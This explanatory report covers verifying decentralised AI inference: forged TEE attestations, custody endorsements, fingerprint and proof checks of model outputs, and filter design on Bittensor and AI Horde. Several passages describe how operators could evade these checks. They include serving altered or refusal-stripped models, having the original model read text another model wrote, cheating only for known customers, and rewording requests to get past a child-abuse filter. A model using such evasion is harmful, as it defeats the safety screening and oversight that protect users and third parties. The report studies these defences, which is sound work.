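Isolation also has limits, even against an operator who never opens the machine. AMD's *TDXRay* describes research in which software on the host traced how a protected virtual machine used its memory. AMD considers these techniques known and outside its threat model, and leaves it to software developers to limit what the traces reveal. For the user with the medical question, such tracing threatens privacy more than it threatens safety screening.

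### Targon's assumption

Targon, the permissionless network that releases a disk key only to an attested machine, accepts anonymous and unverified hardware providers. Patidar and colleagues assume a hostile provider has full physical control of the machine, chooses its operating system and firmware settings, and may collude with other providers. They also assume the provider cannot forge an attestation.

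The 2025 finding undermines this combination because the researchers used physical control to forge attestations. Intel's notice covers both processor families that Patidar and colleagues recommend. Their paper does not mention the finding, although it is dated 27 July 2026, nine months after the notice, and two of its authors work at Intel.

A provider who could forge attestations could obtain the disk key without running the software Targon expects. Targon's other checks would not stop this, because the provider would already be at the Internet address tied to the virtual machine and could forge each repeated attestation too. Since the providers are anonymous, Targon also cannot rely on knowing who holds the machine.

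None of this shows that anyone has attacked Targon, which is not on the Ritual engineer's list of networks where researchers demonstrated the attacks. Targon may also have defences that its paper leaves out. But the paper's guarantee for customers depends on an assumption that the chipmakers do not make.

### How the networks responded

In the September attack, researchers used a false attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential programs, and read confidential data there. They advised networks against "allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes". Secret Network responded that it had already suspended admitting new nodes, drawn up a list of trusted ones and replaced the secret from which the network derives its keys. It planned to admit later nodes by a governance vote, or without a vote if they ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

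Phala, which runs protected cloud machines, shut down its nodes based on SGX, Intel's older kind of TEE. Phala (2025) announced a move to TDX, which it described as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". Four weeks later, the October attack also worked on TDX. A restricted group of gatekeepers held Phala's master key, and no one had joined that group since the network started.

Oasis, another blockchain for confidential programs, already required governance approval to join the committee that manages its keys. Nodes running its confidential programs had to stake at least 5 million of its ROSE tokens, which made joining expensive but did not show who could physically open the server. After a private warning about the attacks, Oasis added further governance requirements for committee members.

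Flashbots, a research company, runs BuilderNet, a network of nodes that assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions. Flashbots said that the researchers had attacked a laboratory copy and that the live network was not at risk. BuilderNet's operators must use approved clouds, and the network checks their IP addresses as well as their attestations.

The Ritual engineer claims that every network that published a response either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them. These four responses support the claim. Secret Network added controls, Phala and Flashbots already had them, and Oasis had some and added more. But all four wanted to reassure their users, and a network that still admitted anyone with a valid attestation had little reason to publish a response.

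The engineer goes further and writes that everyone "moved to permissioned" or already was. Targon is a counterexample, which Patidar and colleagues describe as a live platform that admits anonymous providers based on attestation. The engineer also names two exceptions, which are partial because a cloud company still has to hold the hardware. Secret Network lets Azure nodes in without individual approval, and Marlin Oyster describes open admission for operators who use AWS's Nitro Enclaves.

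### Endorsing whoever holds the machine

Several proposals supply the missing evidence about custody. Each processor has a unique identifier that appears in its attestation or in the chipmaker's certificates. In the simplest designs, an organisation signs a statement, called a custody endorsement, that it has possession of the processor with this identifier.

In TEE Anchor, a hosting company would verify that a machine's identifier comes from a genuine processor, then issue a certificate containing it. A verifier would later perform the ordinary attestation check and compare the identifier in the attestation with the one in the certificate. An attacker could copy the company's public certificate and present it with an attestation from a machine at home, but the identifiers would differ. The comparison would still work even if the attacker could forge attestations on the home machine, because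 the chipmaker's certificates tie that machine's signing key to its own identifier.

Sakurai, who works at Acompany, found that the extra step added about 5.2 milliseconds (36%) to a TDX attestation check and 5.5 milliseconds (4.5%) to an SGX check that went through a remote Microsoft service. The prototype also handles AMD processors and Arm's TEE, though he had only an emulator for Arm.

Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft for the IETF, sets out its format. An endorsement names the processor's owner, preferably by an Internet domain the owner controls. POE covers only Intel's TEEs. A cloud company or another service may sign on the owner's behalf, so the verifier must decide whether to trust that signer.

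The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. If a hosting company endorses a server and sells it two years later, the endorsement would remain valid for three more years. Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset whenever ownership changes, which gives the processor a new identifier that the old endorsement does not match. The seller should reset the server before handing it over, because a hostile buyer would have no reason to. In TEE Anchor, the organisation can also publish a list of certificates it has withdrawn.

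The tools for POE were still incomplete in 2026. In June, the Ritual engineer wrote that they had not shipped. In an undated post, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel announced the first version of a generator, which extracted identifiers but did not yet produce signed endorsements. By September, Sakurai described POE as part of Intel's attestation software.

Another method ties the protected program to a trusted platform module (TPM), a component separate from the TEE that stores and can sign measurements of the software a machine started with. A virtual TPM (vTPM) is a software version that the cloud company provides. The TEE's attestation authenticates the TPM's signing key, and the cloud company certifies that the TPM is its own. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes one such protocol, Data Center Execution Assurance, as combining a root of trust from the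 chipmaker with one from the data-centre operator. Sakurai cites the protocol designers' figures of about 300 milliseconds for a statement from a vTPM and 550 for one from a physical TPM.

The TPM can also fail. *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers*, a May 2026 draft from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, gives advice on protecting physical TPMs from tampering inside data centres. Flashbots acknowledges that the October paper also mentions forged TPM statements from Azure, but says that BuilderNet's address list would still keep out a machine that used them. Networks that admit nodes on Azure's signature alone lack this second check.

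When a hosting company cannot or will not sign anything, members of the Proof of Cloud alliance can vouch for where particular machines are. Secret Network, Phala, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion launched the alliance. In June 2026, only its first level was working. At that level, people confirm in person that a provider controls a machine. Planned levels would add TPM evidence and continuous monitoring. The Ritual engineer doubts that inspecting processors one by one can work at scale. Outsiders could not yet search the alliance's registry, and Sakurai notes that each addition requires a majority vote.

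| Method | Whom the verifier trusts, besides the chipmaker | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The signer, who may be the owner or a delegate | Intel only, and no way to revoke one endorsement |
| Proof of Cloud | The witnesses, the alliance's voting members, and the hosting company after the inspection | Slow registration |
| vTPM binding | The data-centre operator and the TPM | The TPM needs protection of its own |
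| TEE Anchor | The organisation that signs for its machines | No defence against misconduct or lax security at that organisation |

Some clouds already provide evidence that they have custody of a machine. Only AWS can issue the Nitro attestations used in the prototype by Jin and colleagues, so a valid one also shows that AWS runs the machine. Azure signs a statement that a machine runs in its cloud, but the hardware measures an intermediate layer of Microsoft's software, and outsiders cannot confirm that the running layer matches its published source code. Google signs such a statement for a service that runs customers' packaged programs, but in June 2026 it did not sign one for ordinary protected virtual machines. The Ritual engineer reported that Google was working on one.

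### When the endorsed owner is the adversary

Suppose the stranger who answers the medical question owns the server and keeps it at home. He can set up his own certificate authority with TEE Anchor and certify that he owns the machine. The certificate would be correct, but the user would learn only that the machine belongs to the person the attestation was meant to constrain. Sakurai states that the design does not consider attackers with physical access to the endorsing organisation's machines.

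The other repairs don't change this, because showing where a machine is or who holds it doesn't stop the holder from opening it. The stranger can still tamper with the server the day after an alliance member inspects it. An endorsement with a real name at least gives a court or a network someone to hold responsible if the tampering is discovered.

Custody evidence helps most when the operator and the holder of the hardware are different parties. An operator who rents a server in an endorsed data centre controls the software but cannot open the machine. The hosting company then provides the physical protection that Anderson assumed for his reference monitor. The user still has to trust the company not to help the operator, and to keep visitors and dishonest staff away from the machine.

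Large cloud companies have a strong reason not to steal their customers' data. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's attestation before moving to Apple in 2025, called it a mistake to design this technology so that nobody has to trust the host. She thinks its value lies in making forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive, and that a company would not order staff to steal from customers when a single whistleblower could ruin a business worth billions. A stranger with one server has no such business to lose. The Ritual engineer, who quotes her, argues that Google could in principle tamper with protected machines through start-up data that the attestation does not adequately cover. Users of these machines must therefore trust Google as well as the chipmaker.

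None of these assurances constrains the fraudster, who can use a node without attestation.

### More operators make checks stronger and secrets weaker

A user could depend less on any one machine by sending the same request to several operators. This strengthens integrity, meaning that the program runs as promised, because one honest node is enough to expose a difference in the results. But it weakens confidentiality, because any dishonest node can leak a secret that the nodes all hold.

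Suppose each of N operators independently has probability p of having tampered with their node. A false result can go unnoticed only if all N have tampered and return the same false result, which has probability at most p^N. The secret is exposed if at least one has tampered, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, as in the search for an unscreened node.

The following figures assume, for illustration, that p is 5%.

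| Nodes handling the request | Chance that every node is compromised | Chance that at least one is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 5 | under 0.0001% | 23% |

The table overstates the benefit if one operator runs several of the nodes under different names. A clinic could guard against this by choosing nodes in data centres with different endorsers, as long as it also knows that different operators rent them.

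To screen a draft answer, the clinic could send it to three nodes that run the same screening program and use it only if all three approve. A node that skipped the check and approved everything could not get a bad answer through unless the other two did the same. Waiting for all three verdicts lets the clinic stop a bad answer before it is used, not just detect it afterwards. If the verdicts differ, the clinic knows something is wrong, though not necessarily which node is at fault.

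But all three nodes would read the patient's question and the draft answer. Secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic techniques, can split data so that no node sees all of it, but the Ritual engineer warns that it adds delay and network traffic and reduces how much work the nodes can do. A clinic that cares about both privacy and screening may prefer one machine in a data centre it trusts.

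The same trade-off affects a developer who releases the key to encrypted weights only to attested nodes. More nodes can serve more customers, but a single leak of the weights ends the developer's leverage. If each of 100 independent operators has a 1% chance of extracting and publishing them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

A network can limit the damage from a compromised node by giving fewer nodes access to each secret and by replacing secrets often. Oasis limits which nodes hold each key. It also changes the keys that encrypt transactions at regular intervals and erases the old ones, so a node compromised after that cannot use them to read earlier transactions. These measures work less well for model weights, because a network cannot erase a copy that an operator has already made.

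### Open admission or trusted custody

A network that admits anyone with suitable hardware cannot also require every machine to be in trusted hands. It can require each machine to have an acceptable endorsement, but then someone must decide which endorsers to accept. Networks that rely on attestation therefore need an authority to establish who holds each machine, just as Douceur found that networks need one to establish identities.

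The Ritual engineer argues that participation based on endorsements can still count as permissionless, depending on how strict the definition is. With POE, smaller hosting companies could vouch for their servers on the same terms as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Operators could then choose among many companies in different countries, and no single endorser could keep them all out. As of June 2026, the engineer knew of no network that accepted endorsements from several hosting companies and let outsiders verify every one on a blockchain.

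One reader of the survey asked whether this just meant trusting the big cloud companies. The engineer replied that those companies can provide custody today, but conceded that a government with power over them remains a threat. Another reader objected that admission rules need not concentrate power, since existing members could vouch for newcomers under strict procedures. Members could decide who joins the network this way, but they cannot vouch for who has access to a newcomer's machine if they have never seen it.

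Operators with machines at home would still be excluded. Darkbloom, a project by Eigen Labs, tries to include them by running AI models on ordinary Apple computers. Apple's hardware protects the signing keys, but the isolation depends on the operating system rather than encrypted memory. The Ritual engineer compares the strength of this isolation to that of a well-secured software container, which is a much weaker barrier than a server's TEE is meant to be. Eigen Labs also runs the central service that coordinates the computers.

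Flashbots launched the Trustless TEE Initiative to develop hardware that would stay secure in a hostile owner's hands. In one of its designs, the chip regenerates its signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it, and probing tends to destroy those variations. That signing component alone is a four-year research programme, and a complete processor based on such ideas still needs a feasibility study.

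## Experiments in checking a node's answers without trusted hardware

A verifier can check answers from a server in someone's home, although no data centre operator vouches for the machine. In the methods tested so far, which need no special processor, the verifier examines an answer, or a small proof sent with it, to decide whether the agreed model produced the answer. Open weights make this easier because the verifier can download and run the same model.

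The simplest check, repeating the request on a trusted machine and comparing the two texts, fails because even unmodified machines often produce different texts for the same request.

### Why honest machines disagree

A GPU keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

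A large model performs billions of additions for every token. Their order, which affects rounding, depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can decide between them, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which the same software ran one request 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of two open-weight models, and the answers never matched exactly.

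Special software can remove most of these differences on one type of hardware. Nodes run by strangers use many types of hardware, so a verifier has to either tolerate small differences or make every node calculate in whole numbers, which don't need such rounding.

### Statistical tests of ordinary answers

The least demanding method needs only the node's answers to test requests. The verifier sends these requests through the node's API, the interface that other software uses to reach it, and compares the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model.

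Cai and colleagues tested whether text classifiers could expose providers that compress a model to 8 bits per weight to save money. They trained the classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The classifiers identified the compressed versions with 49% to 52% accuracy, no better than guessing. In earlier research, classifiers had reached about 98% accuracy when telling unrelated models apart, and around 80% when telling apart larger and smaller models of the same series.

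A second test compares the overall distribution of answers. When only 20% of a large model's answers came from the compressed copy, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. Exam scores also helped little, because Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge and its compressed version scored 77.8%. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known exam questions and send them to the real model.

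A model's token probabilities are much better evidence, and Cai and colleagues consider them good enough to reveal compression. But four of the 11 providers they surveyed in March 2025 did not release these probabilities.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a newer test for relays, which are services that forward requests to other companies' models. The test builds a reference fingerprint for each of 16 models, checks whether a relay's answers fit the claimed model's fingerprint, and estimates what share of requests went to a substitute. That estimate addresses the partial substitution that defeated the earlier test. But the main benchmark swaps one named model for another, which is usually easier to detect than compression.

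### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

A node can supply better evidence by recording some of the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) takes these from the model's last internal layer. For every 32 tokens, the node finds the 128 largest values, which rounding affects least, and encodes them and their positions as a 258-byte fingerprint. It sends the fingerprints with the answer.

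The verifier runs the request and the finished answer through its own copy of the model. This is much faster than writing the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once. The verifier then compares its 128 values with the node's. It rejects the answer if more than 38 pairs differ in exponent (the part of a stored number that sets its scale), or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

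| What the node did | Values differing in exponent, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the agreed model, on various GPUs and software | at most 28 |
| Added hidden instructions to the request | at least 67 |
| Ran a different model | at least 125 |

Ong and colleagues found no false alarms and no missed changes in these tests, which used models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. One of the hidden instructions told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement whenever someone asked about health. The user with the medical question could not have detected this instruction from the text alone. Fingerprinting took 0.26 milliseconds per token on a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking took 81 milliseconds.

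Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit calculation, and they expect slight retraining or minor changes to the instructions to be hard to detect too. They also warn that a hostile customer might search for requests that make an honest node fail the check.

A more serious weakness is that the fingerprint shows only that the agreed model has read the text, not that the model wrote it. An operator could have an altered model write the forged bank letters, run them through the original model, and send the resulting fingerprint, which would match perfectly. An operator could also cut costs by having a small model write the text and the large model only read it, which is cheaper than having the large model write.

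*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC to check work from untrusted nodes while training a model. Validators checked randomly chosen batches up to 100 times faster than the nodes had generated them. They paid for valid batches and penalised invalid ones. They also checked how the nodes had chosen their tokens, which TOPLOC does not cover.

### Repeating the random choices

Karvonen and colleagues check the writing itself. A model normally chooses among likely tokens with some randomness. In one common method, the software gives each candidate a total:

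total = model's score + temperature × random number,

and picks the candidate with the highest total. The temperature is a setting that controls how much chance matters. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. A verifier who knows the seed can therefore work out which token the node should have picked.

When the node's token differs, the verifier measures the gap between the highest total and the total for the node's token. Rounding could explain a gap of 0.02, such as between totals of 7.30 and 7.28, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 4. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with those from honest machines.

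The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. Over 98% of tokens from honest nodes matched the verifier's exactly. The method detected weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens, using detectors calibrated for a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Compressing only the model's working memory to 8 bits was subtler and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

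The smallest changes were harder to detect when honest nodes ran on different GPUs. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the average gap could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. Detection recovered when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the node, or when its score gave more weight to rare large gaps.

This check adds no work for the node and works with unmodified vLLM, a widely used serving program. Sampling at temperature zero involves no random choices, so a user can already check a service without agreeing on a seed.

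The operator with the bank letters could no longer pass off the altered model's text as the original's by having the original read it. If the original would have refused, the gap would probably be large at the first words of a letter. But a model that has lost only its refusals may choose nearly the same tokens as the original on harmless requests. The experiments did not test such a model.

Karvonen and colleagues also developed their own fingerprint. It detected 4-bit compression within two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC, but it has the same weakness with text that another model wrote.

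### What the checking server has to be trusted with

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use seeded recomputation to catch a hacked server that hides stolen model weights in its answers. A separate server rechecks a random sample of the company's traffic. For this to work, they assume that:

- the checking server is honest and runs the right model;
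- a tamper-evident log records every request, answer and seed;
- nobody can predict or influence which answers the server will check;
- no answer leaves the data centre without a matching request.

A company can try to meet all of these conditions in its own data centre. On a network of independent nodes, the first and third conditions require everyone to trust whoever runs the checking server, although several servers could repeat one another's work. The node or the customer has to cooperate to provide the log, which gives the checking server access to private requests, including the medical question. The last condition cannot be met, because nobody controls what other data leaves a machine in the operator's home.

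The checking server also sets how much variation counts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues found that running the 30-billion-parameter model in one popular program produced deviations about as large as those from compressed working memory. They excluded the program from their main results and noted that the user must decide whether such differences matter. A network that also excluded the program would fail honest operators who used it.

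### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a user check a node's answer without trusting a checking server. The model's developer, or anyone else with the weights, publishes a commitment, a short value that binds the publisher to those weights. The node then proves that a model with those weights produced the answer, and the user's software can check the proof without running the model. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret, which matters less when they are already public.

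Such proofs used to be far too slow. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, according to measurements in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The paper's method commits to the computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the values along a path through it. It is faster because it checks only part of the computation.

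Two systems from November 2026 prove much larger computations. Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights secret, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports its performance. MoonMath.ai's system, described in Solberg's *Sable* (2026), does not hide the weights and is meant for open-weight models.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
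|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters (about 17 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | about 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| GPU time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |

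The two ratios in the third row use different serving software as their baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives a better sense of progress. It reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model. But progress is uneven. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a system running on ordinary processors needed 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens from the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

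FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and does not cover random sampling. Its main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, but Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token made no measurable difference to speed. Sable proves the whole reply, including the random sampling and where the model stopped, and Solberg tested it on up to 16,384 tokens.

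Both systems replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, which makes the result exactly reproducible but changes the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same next token first as the original did at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. An honest node therefore has to serve customers the whole-number version to be able to prove its answers later.

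Song (2026), an independent researcher, claims in *FlashProve-Next* to have removed this restriction. The paper reports proofs for ordinary serving software with random sampling, and a checking time of 10.1 milliseconds. If other researchers confirm this, operators could keep the software they already use.

To rely on a Sable proof, the user's software must also get the commitment from a source other than the node, or compute it from the published weights. It must choose its own random value for the seed, and it must have the entire text the model received, including any instructions the operator put before the question. Otherwise the proof may be valid for a different request.

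Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents of GPU time, which is too expensive for many small jobs. If the weights are open, an auditor with a GPU can reach the same certainty at roughly a fortieth of the cost by rerunning the request and checking that the texts match exactly. This works because the whole-number model gives the same result on every machine. The proof is more useful to a clinic that has only an ordinary computer and does not want to trust an auditor.

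### How many answers to audit

Since checking takes computing power, a network may audit only a sample. Suppose a node cheats on a share f of its jobs, chosen at random, and each audit of a dishonest job exposes it with probability d. As in the search for an unscreened node, the chance that n random audits catch the node at least once is

1 − (1 − f × d)^n.

| Number of audits | Node cheats on 1% of jobs, perfect check | Node cheats on 1% of jobs, check catches half |
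|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 95% |

The number of audits needed hardly depends on how many jobs the node handles, so a busy network can audit a tiny fraction of its traffic. Detection may still be slow. If a node handles 100 jobs an hour and the network audits 1% of them, 300 audits take 12.5 days, and the node will have cheated on about 300 jobs by then. Whether the risk of getting caught deters the operator depends on how much the operator would lose.

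False alarms add up in the same way. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, an honest node has a 95% chance of at least one flag in 300 audits. A network that confiscated deposits at the first flag would punish the honest node about as often as the node that cheats. The network could recheck flagged answers more strictly, perhaps by demanding a proof, or act only when a node has many more flags than honest nodes do. Pooling all of a node's answers before testing them is less suitable here, because the 99% of the cheating node's answers that are honest would make the other 1% harder to detect.

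These figures assume that the operator cheats at random. If an operator cheats only for customers it knows, it will answer every test request from an auditor honestly, so no number of tests will catch it. Sampling from a complete log of jobs works better but can still miss a small customer. If the fraudster places five orders and the network audits 1% of all jobs, the chance that it audits any of the five is only about 5%. The fraudster can also send the orders directly to the node and keep them out of the log.

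### Including the screening program

All these experiments checked models that write text. To extend the methods to screening, the network would have to specify the screening program in advance, just as it specifies the model. An auditor could then run that program on the logged request and answer. If the program blocks an answer that the node delivered, the node probably skipped the screening or ignored the result, unless the case was so close that rounding could have changed it.

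If the screening program would approve an answer, the text alone won't show whether the node ran the program, because a harmless answer looks the same either way. To show that it did, the node would have to send a fingerprint or a proof of the program's computation with every answer, before knowing which answers the network would audit. Nobody has measured the error rates of such a check in the work described here, but many screening programs are language models, so the same techniques should apply.

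As with attestation, proving that the agreed screening program ran would not show that its verdict was right, and a fraudster could still choose a model and a manifest without safeguards.

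## Observations of networks whose operators set their own filters

Researchers usually test these checks on nodes that they run themselves. They have to study live networks to learn how real operators and users behave. Public blockchains are among the easiest to study because anyone can read their records. These records include the registries under the ERC-8004 standard, where software agents find and rate one another.

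### Ratings of agents on three blockchains

ERC-8004 leaves each agent's owner to decide what to filter. Its reputation registry blocks only ratings of an agent by its owner or authorised operator. The registry recognises them by their wallet addresses, so an owner can get around the rule by opening another wallet.

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They also downloaded the files linked to these records and noted the transaction fees. To look for reviewers under common control, they traced each reviewer's wallet to whoever first funded it and flagged reviewers who shared a funder.

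| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
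| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of money does not prove that wallets have the same owner, since a single account at a cryptocurrency exchange might fund the wallets of many unrelated customers. Xiong and colleagues excluded sources that were smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain), but some reviewers they flagged may still have been independent. Coincidence is less likely for the largest groups, whose wallets rated many agents, giving the same scores with the same labels. On Base, one wallet rated the same agent 1,181 times.

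Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9.1 points on BSC.

The cost in the table's last row is the fee for submitting one rating. One is often enough because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and accepts almost any number. If an agent has n ratings that average m, a single new rating of

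(n + 1) × t − n × m

moves the average to any target t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

If the registry capped ratings at 100, an attacker who wanted to raise a score to t would need

n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

top ratings, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 85 would need five of them to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needed only one. On Base, the median agent whose income the researchers could trace had received 70 cents in payments, about 259 times the cost of the attack.

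Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or trimmed average instead. An attacker has to supply about half of the ratings to control a median. But flagged reviewers already supplied more than 90% of the ratings on BSC and Base, so the registry would also have to limit how much each of these reviewers counts, as the researchers propose.

Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the blockchain, came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) also gives a figure of more than 98%, but takes it from Xiong and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation. Some reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had sent at least one payment of the type that x402, a payment system for agents, uses for the digital dollar USDC. Only 6.2% had sent one during the study period.

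If the registry required proof of payment, fake ratings would cost more, but it would still count the fraudster's genuine praise for the forged bank letters.

The clinic cannot learn from these ratings whether an agent screens its answers. Reviewers can label a rating however they like. Some reviewers on Base used the label "safety-score", but the standard does not define what that score measures, and some of the values were above 100.

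Zhang and colleagues propose a way to limit how much money clients can lose to providers with fake reputations. Agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, starting from a few that everyone accepts as honest, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the payer to the recipient. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, honest clients' possible losses stayed within the limit. Approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents. The scheme protects clients from providers that take their money and deliver nothing, but it does not protect third parties, such as people who receive forged bank letters.

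### What Bittensor pays for

Bittensor pays its nodes in newly created units of its cryptocurrency, TAO. It consists of subnets, each devoted to a task such as generating text or images. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants each. Some participants, called miners, run the models. Others, called validators, send the miners work and score the results. Miners collectively receive 41% of the new TAO, validators collectively receive another 41%, and the subnet's owner receives 18%.

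The network takes the median of the validators' scores, weighting each validator by its stake, the TAO that it and its supporters have locked up. Scores far from this median count for less, and validators that stay close to it earn more.

Each subnet's creator decides what miners do and how validators score it, so safety affects the score only if someone makes it a criterion. One creator could tell validators to send forbidden requests and give low scores to miners that answer them, while another could reward miners for answering. Even in a subnet that penalizes answering, a validator that enforced the rule would earn less if the validators with most of the stake ignored it.

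In *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), Lui and Sun examined how scores and stake relate to pay. They analysed about 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets across all 64 subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025. Lui and Sun both work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI project.

The relationships were measured as correlations, where 1 means two quantities rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they have no linear relation.

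| | Correlation of pay with stake | Correlation of pay with performance score |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | about 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. If so, adding safety to a miner's score might change its pay very little. But the figures for miners could instead mean that higher pay leads to higher stake, since miners that earn more TAO may lock up more of it. The performance score is also an imperfect measure of quality. For miners, it reflects how much validators agree about their work, and validators can agree on a bad standard. The score does not measure safety separately.

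The findings on stake concentration are clearer. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. One person can own several wallets, so control may be even more concentrated.

Such concentration makes a safety rule easier to enforce. If a few large validators agreed to test whether miners screen their answers, every miner in the subnet would have to pass the test to get paid. But the same validators could also drop the rule, and a miner could screen the answers it sends to validators but not those it sends to its own customers.

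The data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new TAO among subnets. Lui and Sun expected the change to affect concentration, so their figures may not describe the network in 2026.

### Filters on a volunteer network

AI Horde is a network in which volunteers let strangers use their computers to generate images and text. Some of its safety filters run on the volunteers' machines. A central server receives each request, splits it into jobs and hands them to nodes, known as workers. Operators earn points called kudos, which give their own requests priority. According to AI Horde's glossary, people can give kudos away but not sell them.

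The network's strictest rule forbids child sexual abuse material. *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion*, written by the network's founder under the name dbzer0, describes two filters for such material. The first checks the text of every request against a long list of word patterns before any worker receives the request. Some users kept rewording their requests to get past the list, and the founder kept extending it, which he called "inherently a losing game".

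The founder therefore added a second filter, which runs on the worker and checks the finished image using CLIP, a model that estimates how well a word describes a picture. The filter blocks an image that scores high both for sexual content and for the presence of a child. Certain words in the request make the filter stricter by adding 0.05 to a score, which is a large change because most words score between 0.13 and 0.22. The founder reports few false alarms in his own tests, most of them on anime drawings, but gives no error rates. He did not expect the filters to catch everything, but hoped they would frustrate persistent offenders enough to make them leave.

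Operators also have settings of their own. AI Horde's *bridge data fields* lists them with their explanations.

| Filter | Where it runs | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns for child abuse material | Before any worker receives the request | Whoever runs the central service |
| Scan of finished images for child abuse material | Worker | An operator who edits the worker's code |
| Filter for sexual images | Worker | The operator, in the settings, for requests that allow such images |
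| List of words that make the worker refuse a job | Worker | The operator, in the settings |
| List of words that trigger censoring of an image | Worker | The operator, in the settings |

Users and operators with the same preferences can find each other. An early version of one of the network's apps let users mark a request as sexual, and the server then sent it only to workers that accepted such requests. dbzer0 noted in *0.9.0* that all workers did at the time. Users can also name workers to use or avoid, for slightly more kudos. A user who knew of a worker without the image scan could therefore choose it, though the request would still have to pass the first filter.

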